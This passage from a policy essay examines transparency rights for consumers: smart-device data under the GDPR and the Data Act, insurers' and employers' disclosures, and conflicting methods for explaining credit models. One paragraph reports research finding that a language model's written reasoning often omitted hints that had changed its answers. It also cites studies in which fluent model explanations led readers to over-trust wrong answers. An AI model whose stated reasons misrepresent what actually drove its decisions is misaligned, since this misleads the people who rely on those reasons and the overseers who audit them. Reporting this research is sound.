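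The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because UL Solutions, the testing company in charge, took part in a joint venture with a Chinese firm and had testing sites in China. CTIA Certification, another organisation due to approve labels, left in August, according to an FCC notice. The mark had apparently not reached shops by early December. Neenan (2026) reported that UL Solutions stepped down on 19 December. On 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) appointed the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator, but the details of the programme were still to be settled.

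Even if the label worked, only manufacturers that support their products for a long time would have a strong reason to apply for it, and the others could sell their products without it. Buyers might learn to distrust products without the label, but only once it is common.

### No screen, and guests who never agreed

A television can show a notice on its screen, but a doorbell has only a button, a lens and perhaps a light. Urquhart, Lodge and Crabtree, in *Demonstrably doing accountability in the Internet of Things*, connect the lack of controls on such devices with opaque data flows and inadequate ways of consenting. Nominet's *Privacy guidelines for IoT* suggests offering choices at the point of sale, during setup, in a phone or web dashboard, or through a QR code on the device. All but the QR code reach only the person who bought or set up the device.

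The Cyber Resilience Act has the same difficulty at the end of a product's life. Where technically feasible, manufacturers must notify users that support has ended. For the doorbell, that probably means a message in an app the owner may have stopped opening.

Sandra Wachter, one of the scholars in the dispute over the GDPR's right to an explanation, presents a three-step transparency model for connected devices in *The GDPR and the Internet of Things* (2018). The model draws on the devices' known privacy risks, the weaknesses of the GDPR's binding provisions, and the regulation's governing principles. From these she derives eleven guidelines for telling users more than the law strictly requires.

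An obvious risk for the man in Lyon is that a company could combine records from his television and doorbell to infer his working hours, his religion or when the flat is empty. The GDPR requires the company to state its purposes, but he might read "to personalise our services" without thinking of these inferences. Under the principle of transparency, the company should tell him at setup which inferences it draws. This would be more useful to him than the file formats that the Data Act requires companies to disclose, because the inferences are what could hurt him. However, a company that profits from the inferences has little reason to follow a voluntary guideline about them.

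Wachter's approach also works better for owners than for their visitors. A courier who rings the doorbell hasn't accepted any terms or seen a setup screen. Under the Data Act she is not a "user", because she neither owns the doorbell nor has a contract for it, so she cannot request its data. The Act does give her some protection from the owner, who can demand other people's personal data from the manufacturer only with a valid legal basis under the GDPR.

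The GDPR may also require the owner to inform the courier. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but in *Ryneš* (2014), a case under the previous data protection law, the CJEU held that a home camera filming a public footpath fell outside that exemption. The owner probably needs a sign if the doorbell films the pavement, but not if it films only his porch. The courier can ask the manufacturer for any data it holds about her, but it may be unable to identify her in its clips unless she sends a photograph, which would give it more data about her.

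In Dallas, a visitor usually has less legal protection. According to Briefly's *Texas is suing all of the big TV makers*, Texas alleges that televisions also capture doorbell and security camera streams when people watch them on the screen. If the sister checks her front door on her television, her consent to the tracking would not protect the neighbour standing outside.

### Why did the doorbell not ring?

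Suppose a video doorbell in Lyon mistakes a courier for a cat and sends no alert, so the parcel goes back to the depot. The GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply, because the missed alert has no legal effect on the buyer and is not as serious as a refused loan. Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply either, because Annex III does not list video doorbells that detect movement. The buyer also has no right under these provisions to an explanation of why his television recommends horror films.

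Suppose a home motion sensor's software attributes a movement at 14:10 to a cat, and the owner wants to know why. Under the EU Data Act, the owner can request the motion readings and the metadata needed to interpret them, which might show that the sensor did register something at that time. But a recital excludes information that a company infers from the data with complex proprietary algorithms, so the owner could confirm that the sensor worked and still not learn why the software identified a cat.

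Noto La Diega and Sappa argue that GDPR rights and the exceptions to trade secrecy can rebalance the relationship between consumers and large device companies such as Amazon. The rights they cite include access, data portability and the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Their case is convincing for access and portability, which apply to the personal data a doorbell collects, however trivial the use of that data. It is much weaker for automated decisions, because home devices make so few decisions that qualify.

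The lack of a required explanation matters less for a connected doorbell than for a loan decision. If the doorbell keeps missing visitors, the buyer can use consumer rights to demand a repair or replacement without knowing how the software works. A rejected loan applicant has no equivalent remedy. Requiring manufacturers to explain every missed alert would also be expensive, and few people would read the explanations.

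The argument fails when a device, or the company behind it, can lock a user out. In 2023 Amazon locked a Baltimore man out of his account for about a week after a delivery driver mistakenly reported hearing a racist remark from the man's doorbell. The lockout disabled his voice-controlled smart home. The driver had apparently misheard an automated greeting. To clear himself, the man needed to know why he had been locked out, and his doorbell recordings helped him do it.

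A landlord could let software disable a tenant's smart lock when the rent is late. In the EU, locking someone out of their home would almost certainly count as a significant effect, so the tenant could demand an explanation if nobody had reviewed the decision. Colorado's act on automated decisions might apply from January 2027 because it covers housing. In both places, the tenant's right would come from the effect of the decision. The rules on connected products would only entitle the lock's buyer to know what data it collects and, from December 2027 in the EU, when its updates end.

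## Whether notices and explanations help consumers: the studies

Between December 2018 and May 2021, researchers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden recruited 26 people to ask their home insurers how software had set their premiums. Each person contacted a different insurer and cited the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

Most of the insurers answered, and the researchers could confidently identify a GDPR breach at only three insurers, for missing or late replies. But no reply covered everything that plausibly affects a premium. Insurers named factors such as address and age, rarely explained how much each one counted, and never gave a counterfactual explanation. Two Danish insurers listed the exact discounts in the customer's price. Others denied having made an automated decision. One Finnish insurer called its price an offer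 rather than a decision, and another replied that an employee took part in the calculation.

These denials may have been correct. A home insurance premium rarely affects someone as seriously as a refused loan, so some insurers may have told customers more than the GDPR required. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that insurers broke the law. It does give a decent indication of what insurers tell customers who ask, although only one customer asked each company.

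Asking for information also takes some persistence. In spring 2021, researchers in Germany watched 12 people request the same information from 11 household insurers. One insurer explained customers' rights in a PDF linked only from its privacy page. Another never replied, and when the customer phoned after two months, she learned that nobody read the data protection mailbox. Another customer received a consent form for advertising. Two customers who asked the same insurer got different answers. The most useful reply listed the data behind the premium and some of the weights, so the customer could work out what to change. All 12 people had a template letter and a researcher with them, which most policyholders don't.

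### Employers that may or may not be breaking the law

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to post a yearly audit for race and sex bias and to tell candidates about the software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. The search and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

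Nobody outside the companies can tell how many of the employers without a notice are breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides whether this describes its own hiring and does not have to publish its reasoning. An employer without a notice may use no software, may give it little weight, or may be breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. California's rules similarly let companies judge whether their employees' role counts as human involvement, so researchers there will probably face the same difficulty from January 2027.

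The published audits may also be unrepresentative. US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a warning sign. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below four-fifths. Yet auditors told the researchers in interviews that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. An employer that posts a bad result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and its lawyers may consider the fine for not posting a smaller risk.

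New York City did little to check whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline about hiring software never reached the department. It has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

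### After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment

Apparently nobody has repeated the insurance experiment since February 2025, when the CJEU recognised the right to an explanation in CK's case. Newer evidence comes mainly from campaigners and legal disputes.

The Austrian privacy group noyb brings complaints under the GDPR. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 access requests connected with its cases since 2018. Companies answered 16.5% of them satisfactorily and 53.7% incompletely, and ignored almost 30%. These figures are probably worse than the average customer's experience, because a group that litigates will mostly deal with companies it already suspects. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) found that nearly all the major online services it examined handled requests satisfactorily, though some answers were much harder to understand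 than others. Both analyses concern access to data in general, which is easier to provide than an explanation of a decision.

vzbv's *Fehlende Transparenz bei Kreditentscheidungen* (2025) examined how German lenders explain credit refusals. The federation regards the lack of transparency in credit assessments as a central problem. Later that year, a Bavarian court held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight. The Austrian data protection authority found that the agency KSV1870 had scored a customer unlawfully and had given him no meaningful information about the logic. An energy supplier had then automatically refused him a contract. According to noyb, which represented the customer, both companies must now explain their decisions. The judgment has helped people who complain, but it is still unknown whether it has changed the letters that other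 consumers receive.

Data brokers, such as the one that held Kenn Dahl's driving file, often don't tell Americans what happened to their deletion requests. For *Let My Data Go* (2026), researchers sent deletion requests to 322 brokers, and only 97 reported the result. The other 225 may have deleted the data without saying so, but consumers can't check.

### Three true reasons for one refusal

A company that does reply may still choose an explanation that suits it. Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default by starting at 2% and adding:

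- 8 percentage points if he has paid any bill late in the past two years
- 0.1 points for each percent of his card limit that he uses
- 0.3 points for each percentage point by which his loan instalments exceed 30% of his income

In this example, the lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 15%. The applicant has paid three bills late, uses 60% of his card limit and spends 34% of his income on instalments. The average applicant has no late payments, uses 40% of the limit and spends 30% of income on instalments. The applicant's risk is 2 + 8 + 6 + 1.2, or 17.2%, so he is refused. Three common ways of finding the main reason for the refusal give three different answers.

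| How the lender looks for the main reason | Late payments | Card use | Instalments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare him with the average applicant | 8 points | 2 points | 1.2 points | Late payments |
| See how a small change affects the risk | No effect if he had two late payments instead of three | 0.1 points per percentage point | 0.3 points per percentage point | Instalments |
| Find one change he can still make that would get him the loan | He cannot undo them | Reduce to 38% | No reduction is enough | Card use |

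All three answers are true. Shapley attribution, which compares an applicant with a reference group, would give the late payments as the reason. LIME, another popular method, uses predictions for imaginary applicants similar to the real one. It would probably give the instalments as the reason if the imaginary applicants were similar enough. The applicant might then pay down his loans until the instalments took up 30% of his income. That would leave his risk at 16%, and the lender would refuse him again.

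Disagreements between explanation methods are harder to understand when the model is complex. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to a 12-input model's prediction about one person. A Shapley method gave the first input a large role, whereas a method based on counterfactuals gave the ninth input the largest. Bordt and colleagues also found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit data set with 20 factors. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. In a test on diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but the same method explained their predictions differently even for a patient on whom they agreed.

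Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Most had encountered conflicting explanations at work. They had no agreed way of resolving these conflicts and tended to rely on rules of thumb.

Bordt and colleagues consider post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the company and the recipient are opponents. A team debugging its own model benefits from having several explanations, but a lender that expects a complaint can choose the method, the settings, the reference group and even the model to suit its own interests, without lying. An outside examiner may be able to show that an explanation is inconsistent with the decision, but usually cannot show that another explanation was the correct one, because there is no single true reason for a complex model's decision to compare it with.

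Their argument is convincing as long as companies have this much choice, but the law could limit that choice. A regulator could require all lenders to use the same method and reference group, much as the CFPB's commentary describes two methods for scorecards. The required method would not be the only right one, but a lender could no longer change it to suit a particular applicant. Regulators can also test whether a counterfactual is true, though not whether the lender picked it because it was harmless.

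### What simple models cost

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it were always right, the lender could use it instead of the model.

Two comparisons are evidence against the usual objection that simple models predict less well. In 2018 the scoring company FICO held a contest to explain opaque models of loan repayment. Rudin's team tried techniques ranging from linear models to deep neural networks, found differences in accuracy of less than 1%, and entered a readable model instead of explaining an opaque one. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds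 of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for data in tables. The readable models were additive, like the one in the example above, but could fit a curve for each factor instead of a straight line.

Other results are less favourable to simple models. In 2015, Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight credit data sets and found that several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the simple industry standard. Newer additive models have probably closed part of that gap. But in 2025 Hollmann and colleagues presented an improved version of their 2022 neural network, TabPFN. The new version outperformed the previous best methods on small tables of data, but people cannot read it as they would a scorecard. Rudin also limits her claim to data with meaningful factors. A lender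 that feeds raw bank transactions into a model may lose more accuracy by simplifying it.

Even a small loss of accuracy matters at scale. A readable model that was half a percentage point less accurate would make 5,000 more mistakes per million applicants, including some refusals of people who would have repaid. A lender should have to show that loss on its own data before using it to argue for an opaque model. SCHUFA's move from 250 criteria to twelve suggests that at least one large agency found the loss acceptable.

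Using a readable model does not settle which reason was the main one, since the lender in the example had such a model and could still name any of three reasons. But the lender could also give the applicant the whole list of points, and he could then work out that cutting his card use to 38% would be enough.

### What people do with an explanation

People understand simple models better, but that does not always help them notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues had 3,800 participants estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight factors, and some participants could see how it worked. Those who saw how the two-factor model worked were best at predicting what it would do. But participants who saw how the model worked were worse at correcting it when it badly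 misjudged an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information.

Explanations by language models create a different problem because they are easy to read and sound confident. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers' confidence matched accuracy better when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's level of certainty.

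*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Models have improved since these experiments, so people will see fewer wrong answers, but they won't necessarily be better at spotting the ones that remain. The participants also hadn't just been refused a loan, which would have given them a reason to be suspicious. Still, the results are a reason to worry that a fluent explanation from a language model in a lender's letter might persuade an applicant to accept a mistaken refusal, much as AI-written arguments kept most of their influence when they were labelled.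 Naming the agency that supplied the data would at least give the applicant something to check.

An explanation written by a language model may also be untrue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked for cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. That model is now old and its successors may do better or worse, but a lender that lets a language model decide cannot assume that the reasons the model writes are the ones behind its decision.

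#### Winning a dispute

The best evidence that disclosure helps people correct errors is older and does not involve explanations of models. For a 2012 report to Congress, the FTC had 1,001 Americans review their credit reports with a researcher's help. About 26% found what could be a significant error, and 21% got a report changed after disputing it. Scores changed for 13%, and by more than 25 points for about 5%. Participants needed only their data and help reading it, although knowing how the score worked would have told them which errors were worth disputing.

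*Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people who challenge an algorithm need a right to evidence as well as reasons. It classifies disputes by how much access the challengers got and how they ended. Sixteen of its 39 employment cases show why access seems important:

| Access to evidence | Cases | Succeeded | Denied | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
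| None | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

These 16 cases are not a random sample, and access may not have caused the successes. For example, a regulator with strong powers can both obtain evidence and force a settlement. In one of the three successes with full access, Amazon reviewed its own hiring tool and then dropped it, so nobody had to win a dispute. In two of the cases where access was denied, drivers for Uber and Lyft lost because of arbitration, and better explanations would not have got them into court.

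### Readers other than the consumer

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails because people do not read it, cannot understand it or do not use it. They say lawmakers keep adding disclosures because each one seems cheap, and ignore how many a person already receives. They would abolish much of this law. There is good evidence that people do not read disclosures. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of more than 48,000 households and found in 2014 that only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence terms.

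This criticism applies well to a system description that consumers must click a link to read, and to a notice of use that a borrower sees months before a refusal. It applies less well to an adverse action notice, which arrives when the applicant wants an answer and gives only a short list of reasons.

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warn that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which people have rights but lack the time and expertise to use them. This criticism applies to refused applicants too. Edwards and Veale have more confidence in duties that companies must meet before anyone complains, such as impact assessments and certification. Colorado did roughly the opposite in 2026, when it dropped duties of that kind and kept the disclosures.

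Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing inside a system does not give anyone the power to change it. CK's case supports this, since she knew for years that her score made no sense, and Vienna's city administration still declined to enforce the decision in her favour.

People other than consumers can also use disclosures, and some of them have more time and power. All these critics have a strong case if consumers are the only readers, but in New York the comptroller could catch the city's mistakes because the 32 companies had posted their audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) analysed all 44 bias audit reports they could find publicly by November 2024. *Null Compliance* judged that none of the reports it found contained enough explanation to guide a job seeker, but researchers could still use them to assess the law.

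Individual answers can serve the same purpose when people pool them, because pooling reveals patterns that no one could find from a single score. More than 2,400 people requested their data from the Austrian credit agency CRIF, and noyb's *Over 40,000 CRIF queries* (2025) analyses about 28,000 scores. On a scale from 250 to 700, women averaged 547 points and men 522. Scores rose by about 2.6 points per year of age, so a 65-year-old would typically score about 104 points more than a 25-year-old. According to noyb, CRIF had payment records for only about 10% of the population and concedes that it has no information on income or assets.

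The analysis is limited because the participants volunteered and averages do not show how much weight CRIF gives each factor. noyb's chair, Max Schrems, concluded that the scores depend mainly on addresses and that age matters little, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 104 points. CRIF also maintains that its scores do not determine companies' decisions, as SCHUFA once argued about OQ's score. In June 2026 noyb sued for an injunction and invited people to join a class action, in which it hopes to win about €500 per person. Because CRIF disclosed the scores, a court will be able to test both accounts.

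This use of disclosure depends on organisations like noyb, which have lawyers and can recruit thousands of people. It would also be easier if the information were in one place. New York City has no central register of hiring audits, so the students had to click through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for a report, and most of them found nothing.
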